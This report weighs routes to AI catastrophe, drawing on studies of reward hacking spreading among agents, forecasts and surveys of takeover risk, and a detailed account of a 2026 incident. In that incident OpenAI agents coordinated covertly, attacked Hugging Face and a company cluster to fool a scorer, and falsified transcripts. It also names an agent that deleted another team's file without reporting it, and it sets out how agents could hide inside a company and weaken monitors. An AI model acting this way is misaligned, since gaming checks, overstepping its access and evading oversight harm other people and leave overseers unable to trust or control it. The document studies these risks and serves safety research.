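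Saklakov assumes that every attack succeeds. If a failed attack meant a shutdown, the patient AI would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success to make attacking worthwhile, even if carrying out the attack caused it no losses. That is far above the 10 per cent in the simpler model. An AI with something to lose might also prefer to bargain, for example by offering useful work in return for resources or legal protection.

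Such bargains could be hard to keep. Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, and people know this, they have a reason to shut it down first, so peace cannot last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain an advantage over them and AI expects them to try to shut it down. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of why countries fight when both would do better with a deal. One cause is that they misjudge each other's strength, which is a risk with AI because its capabilities are hard to measure. Another is that they can't trust each other's promises. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year has little reason to honour this year's agreement, and people would know that.

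All these models assume that the AI estimates its chances well. An overconfident AI would attack too soon, and people might learn from its failure. An AI might also act early because further training could change its goals, which would be almost as bad for it as being switched off.

### Would AI systems act together?

Companies run thousands of copies of each model, and a plot that needs many of them could fail if one reports it. Suppose 20 AI systems know about a plot and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. But copies of one model may all decide the same way, in which case the chance of secrecy could be close to 95 per cent.

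Agents that can see each other's work may influence one another much more strongly than the trading programs in the Wharton School simulations did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could do a task honestly or cheat to pass an automatic check. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

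Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work. There, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

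These agents were imitating each other, which requires no shared plan. That makes Christiano's comparison with a coup somewhat more plausible. But cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking people, and the instructions came close to inviting it, so the experiments don't show that agents would imitate each other in an attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents did follow one another into an attack on a company. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next, based on a six-day investigation at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in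 under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The AIs already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

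The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. The careers charity 80,000 Hours writes in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the attack required an emergency response but did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers. Other agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. OpenAI then isolated the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold.

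The agents cooperated far more than their tasks required. They divided up the work, took assignments from coordinators, and sometimes agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents active at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. But some agents ignored requests to stop interfering with others' work, some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

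The 90 per cent figure covers only agents that had found the message board, often because they were stuck on an impossible task, so it may not hold for agents in general. Because most of the activity came from copies of one internal model, it is good evidence that copies can work together without being asked, but weak evidence about AI systems from rival companies.

These agents also didn't wait for a better moment. Each had a single task and would stop running when it ended, so it would have no later chance to act from a stronger position. But the project outlasted many of the agents working on it, because new agents read the messages and continued the work. A group could therefore pursue a plan for longer than any of its members ran.

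### Early takeover, poor security or useful warning

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thought leading agents could probably maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within another six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more work, the agents might gain control of the company. By then, governments and armies might depend on its AI.

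This path starts inside one company, as in the case for a sudden attack, but ends after the kind of handover that leads to a late turn. Cotra's "50%" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring how close a takeover is. The agents did little to hide from people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but these were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scoring program. Cotra thinks they could easily have concealed much more had they been trying to deceive human investigators, and fears that the next group will.

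Many security specialists blame OpenAI's precautions instead, and OpenAI's own account contains good evidence for this view. The company already monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but not during this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, the safeguards and instructions used in ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to attack computer systems by more than a factor of 100.

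Poor security explains how the agents got so far, but not why they tried. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that this was mainly a security failure and think extra money would do more good spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply decades-old security methods, because control will have to improve as agents do.

They also count the incident in favour of the continuity hypothesis, but the dates make it less reassuring. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant the agent's activity was. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's agents also made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, and outside researchers did not publish the evidence until 4 September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents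 had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. The failures appeared early, but people were slow to notice or report them. If capabilities can change greatly within months, a warning that takes three months to reach the public may arrive too late.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

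| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 per cent |

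Google DeepMind's three models have cheating rates from 8 to 63 per cent, so capable AI does not have to cheat frequently. OpenAI's rate was low five months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which may also mean that its new training works.

But agents that cheated on only 0.8 per cent of tasks would still cheat 8,000 times a day if they did a million tasks a day. Vaid's experiments also suggest that a model that rarely cheats may do so much more often after seeing another agent succeed by cheating. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats its own figures on cheating as lower bounds because the AI it uses to detect cheating may miss some cases. According to Gibbs, Christiano warns that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator.

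How often an AI agent cheats may matter less than what it can do when it cheats. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's concern that more capable models could find cheats that are more damaging and harder to detect, so the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

### Whether a warning leads to action

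OpenAI itself called the July incident a "warning shot", and the response was quick. 80,000 Hours lists what happened up to the middle of September:

- On 28 July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.
- On 10 August, 30 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions. Their leader later called the answers insufficient.
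- On 27 August, more than 100 companies called for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks but made no binding commitments.
- On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. A week later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI.
- On 12 September, Amodei argued that AI companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Altman agreed.

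This is a strong reaction to an attack that did little lasting damage, and it came from both American parties and from within the industry. But none of these steps was a new law, and development continued. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and METR's assessment of Anthropic found progress at about twice the earlier pace. The July warning may have delayed some models. But according to Gibbs, Christiano was asking companies in November to slow down immediately, "until we actually have the infrastructure to slow down later", which implies that the warning had not produced that infrastructure.

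OpenAI's internal changes went further than the political ones. When a severe alert goes off, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This should raise h in the timing model, but only if the company keeps to the rule when alarms are frequent and each pause delays an expensive project.

Outsiders can't easily check whether companies do this. Wijk and colleagues could study only part of the incident, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR has proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

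A warning also has to identify who is responsible, and Christiano fears that an AI could deliberately confuse people about this. The July incident shows how easily such confusion arises even when no AI intends it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own. A hostile AI could plant evidence against a foreign government, and during a crisis five days would be long enough for that government's rivals to retaliate.

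People may also need AI to understand the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reports that Hugging Face first turned to leading AI models for help, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of malicious software. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. If most defenders relied on the same model as the attacker and had no alternative, they might have to trust that model's analysis of the evidence.

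## What surveys and individual forecasters estimate

Thousands of AI researchers have estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but very few have estimated which route is more likely. The best evidence on that question is a small survey from 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

### A survey that asked about routes

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied. The survey told them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how likely it was that each of these scenarios was the cause:

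| Scenario | What happens | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Sudden attack |
| Part II of *What failure looks like* | Many AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically | Late turn |
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | AI pursues easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence | Gradual disempowerment |
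| War | Developments in AI make a war between people catastrophic | None |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | None |
| Other | Anything else | None |

The median answers for the five named scenarios were almost equal, at between 10 and 12.5 per cent each, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. The means were between 15 and 18 per cent for the named scenarios and 25 per cent for "other".

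This result does not show that researchers thought the routes equally likely, because most had strong opinions that cancelled out. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 per cent each. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5 to 20 per cent. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

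The specialists' median estimate for the first three scenarios combined was 50 per cent, which left about half of the probability for wars, misuse and other causes. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues note that some may have done so because they thought another catastrophe would happen first, not because they found a rapid takeover less plausible.

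The scenarios match the routes only roughly. The "Superintelligence" scenario specifies one AI that becomes powerful quickly, but not how widely people have deployed it by then. So an AI that had run the economy for years before it became powerful enough to attack could fit it. The Part I scenario requires people to lose only "some" influence, which is less than they would lose in gradual disempowerment.

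The survey also defined catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on LessWrong pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-behaved AI would have prevented it. A co-author agreed but guessed that few respondents had thought of such cases.

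No later survey appears to have asked researchers to estimate the probability of each route. A much larger survey in 2023 asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, including one in which AI with the wrong goals becomes very powerful. Those answers don't measure probability, because a person can be extremely concerned about something unlikely. The 2020 answers also came before the recent speed-up in AI research, which makes a sudden attack more plausible than it looked then. Nobody has measured how much this has changed researchers' views.

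### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The largest survey about overall risk is from 2023. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. They worded the main question about risk in three ways and assigned the versions at random.

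| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 per cent | 16.2 per cent |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10 per cent | 19.4 per cent |
| The same as the first version, but within the next 100 years | 5 per cent | 14.4 per cent |

The second version describes one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few percentage points between surveys could come from the wording alone.

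The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 16.4 per cent. A newspaper could accurately report either that the typical researcher sees a 1-in-20 chance or that researchers on average see about a 1-in-6 chance.

The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so it is close to this report's definition of AI catastrophe, but it doesn't distinguish a massacre from a peaceful loss of influence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is still important to know whether AI researchers are concerned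 about existential risk. The survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond a small group of activists, but poor evidence about any particular route.

Survey estimates also depend on who responds. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 blog post, describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7 per cent. The post adds that people who find the question silly may not respond.

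In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried to improve on one-off questionnaires with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The rest were mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Over several months, the participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them.

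| AI causes this by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 per cent of all people die within five years | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent |

The two groups hardly moved towards each other, although the institute had hoped that people with good arguments would persuade the others. Neither event is an AI takeover. An AI that ruled a peaceful population of eight billion would not count in either row, while an AI-assisted war that killed a billion people would count in the first. So the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is not their estimate of the chance that people lose control.

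### Why sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree

The institute then spent eight weeks with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk for a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). By the end, the concerned group estimated a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, and the sceptical group estimated 0.12 per cent.

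The sceptics gave a median chance of 90 per cent that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent, so the sceptics' doubts did not come from expecting AI to stay weak. Some sceptics thought that such an AI would still need physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long list of unusual tasks would still require people. Similar objections weaken the case for a sudden attack.

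The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by about one point on average, so most of the disagreement was about things that nobody could settle within a few years.

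The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics put the chance of such an outcome at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. The wider definition explains part of this. But a sceptic who gives 0.12 per cent for this century and 30 per cent for the next thousand years evidently sees a serious long-term risk from AI. Such a person may find a slow loss of influence quite plausible while dismissing a takeover in the next few decades as absurd.

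### What individuals have said

Christiano's estimates from April 2023 are useful because he separated several outcomes that people often combine. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, made up of 15 per cent for a takeover by AI that people build and 7 per cent for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build.

He put the chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 per cent, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeovers accounted for 11 points of this, and other causes such as war and terrorism for 9. He also thought that people might ruin their future without a takeover or mass death, for example by creating a permanent dystopia or driving themselves crazy during a period of very rapid change. He gave this 15 per cent. The chance of an irreversibly ruined future was therefore:

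22 + 9 + 15 = 46 per cent

Christiano's estimate for AI takeover is 22 per cent, slightly less than half of the 46 per cent total, which also includes other outcomes. Gradual disempowerment could fall partly under the 15 per cent, but he did not estimate it separately.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, showed how he reached his estimate. His 2021 draft report on power-seeking AI multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

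| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65 per cent |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80 per cent |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40 per cent |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65 per cent |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40 per cent |
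| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps gives about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The steps do not specify a route, since either a sudden attack or a late turn could satisfy all six.

In August 2026, Patel asked Greenblatt how likely it was that something would happen by 2040 that people would call a takeover if they were still around to recognise it. Greenblatt answered "maybe around 35 or 40%", according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. He added that a takeover would quite likely happen for some odd reason the two had not discussed, so his estimate covers more than the reward-hacking scenario he had described at length.

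Other researchers estimate the chance of extinction. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the same ten-year risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

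In November 2026, Christiano told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10 per cent if companies moved at full speed without slowing down for precautions. In Toronto, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the three-year risk at close to 50 per cent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, but gives no timeframe.

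| Who | When | What happens | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5 per cent |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | 22 per cent |
| Christiano | 2023 | Most people die | Within ten years of powerful AI | 20 per cent |
| Christiano | 2023 | People irreversibly ruin their future in some way | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46 per cent |
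| Greenblatt | August 2026 | AI takeover | By 2040 | 35 to 40 per cent |
| An Anthropic researcher | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10 per cent |
| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI | No deadline in the estimate | About 50 per cent |
| Turner | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | One in three |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10 than 1 per cent |
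| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Close to 50 per cent |

These researchers are atypical because most of them work on AI safety, which tends to attract people who already think the risk is high. Journalists also have more reason to report a one-in-three chance of extinction than a one-in-a-thousand chance. Sceptics often give no number. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

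### Why the numbers cannot be compared directly

Turner's forecast of one in three is more alarming than Greenblatt's 35 to 40 per cent, even though it is slightly lower. It covers a shorter period and a narrower event, since an AI could take over and leave people alive. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but his definition of a takeover, like the one used here, doesn't require any deaths.

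Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes several events that forecasters may have in mind, including the development of an AI with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, the moment when AI is visibly in charge, and the death of every person. In *AI 2027*, humans lose control more than two years before they are killed, so someone certain that this story would come true could put the chance of "losing control by 2028" at 100 per cent and the chance of "extinction by 2028" at zero.

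Estimates also depend on what people do in response to the danger. In 2023, Christiano told a reader that the chance of a takeover by AI that people build would be about 50 per cent if nobody tried to prevent it. His estimate allowing for realistic efforts was 15 per cent. His 2023 figure of 22 per cent also allowed for people's efforts, while his 2026 figure of 50 per cent assumes that companies fail to take proactive steps, so the two are not directly comparable. His estimate for a world with little or no effort has hardly changed, although the 2023 and 2026 conditions are not identical. The large change is that he now expects the danger within three years.

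We can check whether his two recent estimates fit together. If the risk were the same every year, a 50 per cent chance over three years would mean an annual risk of:

1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 21 per cent

That fits his remark that the one-year risk at full speed is significantly more than 10 per cent. But the same conversion would be misleading for most of the other estimates, because most forecasters expect the bulk of the risk to come soon after AI surpasses people, whenever that is, rather than to be spread evenly over time.

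Small differences between estimates mean little. Christiano told readers to treat his 2023 figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent the next.

### Who has forecast AI progress well

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer Forecasting Research Institute project that surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, who has been on the panel since August 2025, also scored his own forecasts.

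| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32 per cent (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23 per cent (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, at the end of 2026, measured by how long a person would need | 3 hours (most forecasters) | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
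| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4 per cent (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When these executives promised something within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

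This record weakens any low estimate of catastrophe that relies on AI progressing slowly. But the six misses are not independent, because most of them happened when forecasters did not expect the faster progress that began in 2024 to continue. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Someone who predicted rapid progress in AI and slow change in the wider economy would have the best record so far, and under those conditions an AI could become very powerful before most of society depends on it.

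A good record of forecasting AI progress does not make someone a good judge of catastrophe. If Carlsmith's first step, that people can build advanced AI by 2070, were certain, his estimate would rise from about 5 per cent to 8 per cent. Most of his doubt was about whether the systems would be unsafe, whether they would seek power and whether people could stop them, which a mathematics test score doesn't resolve. The institute's sceptics, for example, expected very capable AI but still thought a catastrophe this century extremely unlikely.

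In 2025, the institute scored the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But across the whole tournament, people who forecast short-term events accurately did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk than those who forecast them badly.

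AI may eventually provide better forecasts than either group. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones such as which route AI would take if it caused a catastrophe. An AI's answer to that question would also be hard to trust if the AI might be the attacker.

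Forecasters usually improve by learning that they were wrong, but they can hardly do this with a takeover. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent, and we consider them equally likely to be right. After a year without a takeover, the first would still have a 47 per cent chance of being right. Christiano's three-year estimate is easier to test, because three years without a takeover would lower the equivalent figure to about 33 per cent. But those years would be evidence against his estimate only if the companies had gone ahead without taking the steps he wants.

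## Weighing the most likely outcome against the worst ones

In an invented example of 100 equally likely futures, people avoid an AI catastrophe in 85, lose their influence through gradual disempowerment in 10, and lose to a sudden attack in 5. The example leaves out the late turn for now.

If we rank the futures from best to worst, people avoid catastrophe in the median one. Gradual disempowerment is the most likely route to catastrophe, accounting for 10 of the 15 bad futures. To find which route does the most expected harm, we also need to know how bad each one is.

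Suppose gradual disempowerment destroys 40 per cent of what matters, but half the time people reverse it and lose nothing lasting. A sudden attack destroys everything. Measured in whole futures, the expected losses are:

gradual disempowerment: 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2

sudden attack: 5 × 1 = 5

The attack is half as likely as gradual disempowerment but accounts for two and a half times as much expected harm. Three advisers using these same numbers might seem to a minister to disagree. One could say that things will probably be fine, another that a slow loss of influence is the most likely catastrophe, and a third that preventing an attack matters most.

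Which route is more likely also depends on the definition of catastrophe. If the loss of control must be permanent, only 5 of the 10 gradual futures count, because people later regain control in the others, and the two routes are then equally likely.

### What would reverse the ranking

| Change to the example | Expected loss from gradual disempowerment | Expected loss from sudden attack |
|---|---|---|
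| None | 2 | 5 |
| People never reverse gradual disempowerment | 4 | 5 |
| They never reverse it, and it destroys 60 per cent of what matters | 6 | 5 |
| Gradual disempowerment happens in 30 futures | 6 | 5 |
| A sudden attack happens in only 1 future | 2 | 1 |
| A sudden attack destroys only 30 per cent of what matters, because most people survive and recover | 2 | 1.5 |

The median future is safe in every row, so knowing the median tells us nothing about which route does more harm.

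The 40 per cent is a value judgement that no evidence about AI can settle. Someone who thinks a comfortable life under wise AI is nearly as good as self-government might choose 5 per cent, while someone who thinks self-government is most of what makes the future worth having might choose 90.

Including the late turn can also change the ranking. If 4 of the 10 gradual futures ended in a late turn that destroyed everything, the total loss from gradual handover would be 6 × 0.2 + 4 = 5.2, slightly more than from the sudden attack.

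Money isn't always best spent on the route that does the most harm. Suppose better security would prevent one in ten sudden attacks, saving half a future on average. The same money would save a whole future if it could raise the chance of reversing gradual disempowerment from 50 to 75 per cent.

### Combining forecasters who disagree

The example so far has assumed a 5 per cent chance of a sudden attack. Suppose instead that five forecasters put that chance at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 70 per cent, and all put gradual disempowerment at 10 per cent.

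The median of their estimates is 5 per cent and the mean is 19.2 per cent. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, turns each probability p into odds of p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 2.33)^(1/5) ≈ 0.05

Odds of 0.05 correspond to a probability of about 4.8 per cent, so the median and the geometric mean roughly reproduce the original example. With the arithmetic mean, a sudden attack becomes the more likely catastrophe as well as the more harmful one.

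The methods also react differently when one forecaster changes an estimate.

| Estimates, in per cent | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 70 | 5 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001 | 5 | 19.2 | 1.2 |
| The highest rises to 90 | 5 | 23.2 | 6.1 |

In the second row, one sceptic lowers their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million. The mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls so far that gradual disempowerment has a higher expected harm than an attack. If the sceptic said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others' estimates were.

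Using the median means treating the middle forecaster as a good guide and ignoring how extreme the others are. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the mean is right if one forecaster has the correct model and we have no idea which. It adds that means stay consistent when only one of several outcomes can happen. Suppose three experts each give 50 per cent to a different one of three outcomes and 25 per cent to each of the others. The mean gives each outcome a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5 per cent, which leaves about 2.5 per cent unaccounted for. Medians can have the same problem. In the 2020 survey about routes to catastrophe, the medians add up to at most 82.5 per cent.

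The geometric mean of odds suits cases where an extreme estimate usually reflects stronger evidence. A commenter on the post simulated experts who watched the same evidence build up but stopped at different times. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme estimates, so the geometric mean beat the ordinary mean. He added that the geometric mean and the median also beat the ordinary mean on yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. But those are questions whose answers people can check, and they include no case of human extinction.

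Two other examples from the comments show why no formula can settle the matter. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has found the sequence in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same as for the lottery, but this time the tenth person is right. Nobody knows whether the forecaster who says 70 per cent is more like the tenth person in the first example or in the second.

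The choice of method has made a large difference. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, whereas an ordinary mean of the same results is 9.7 per cent. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. The lower figure describes a typical possible world, and Bates thinks we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3 per cent. The overall risk can still be much higher than the typical one. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the true risk is 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 80 per cent, the overall chance of catastrophe is 8.9 per cent.

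The mean is therefore usually better for calculating expected harm, provided the high estimates are credible. In the example with five forecasters, one person's estimate accounts for 14 of the 19.2 points, so a planner should learn that person's reasons before relying on that figure.

### For and against planning around the worst outcomes

Homeowners don't have a fire in a typical year, but most buy insurance because a fire would ruin them. The same reasoning supports planning around tail outcomes, the extreme and improbable ones. It is even stronger for AI catastrophe, because nobody can insure against extinction or do better next time. After a smaller failure, such as the attack on Hugging Face, people can repair the damage and change the rules.

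Critics reply that this reasoning can justify almost any sacrifice, as long as someone can imagine a large enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction means losing 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it amounts to 10 million expected deaths, and preventing it would take priority over curing most diseases.

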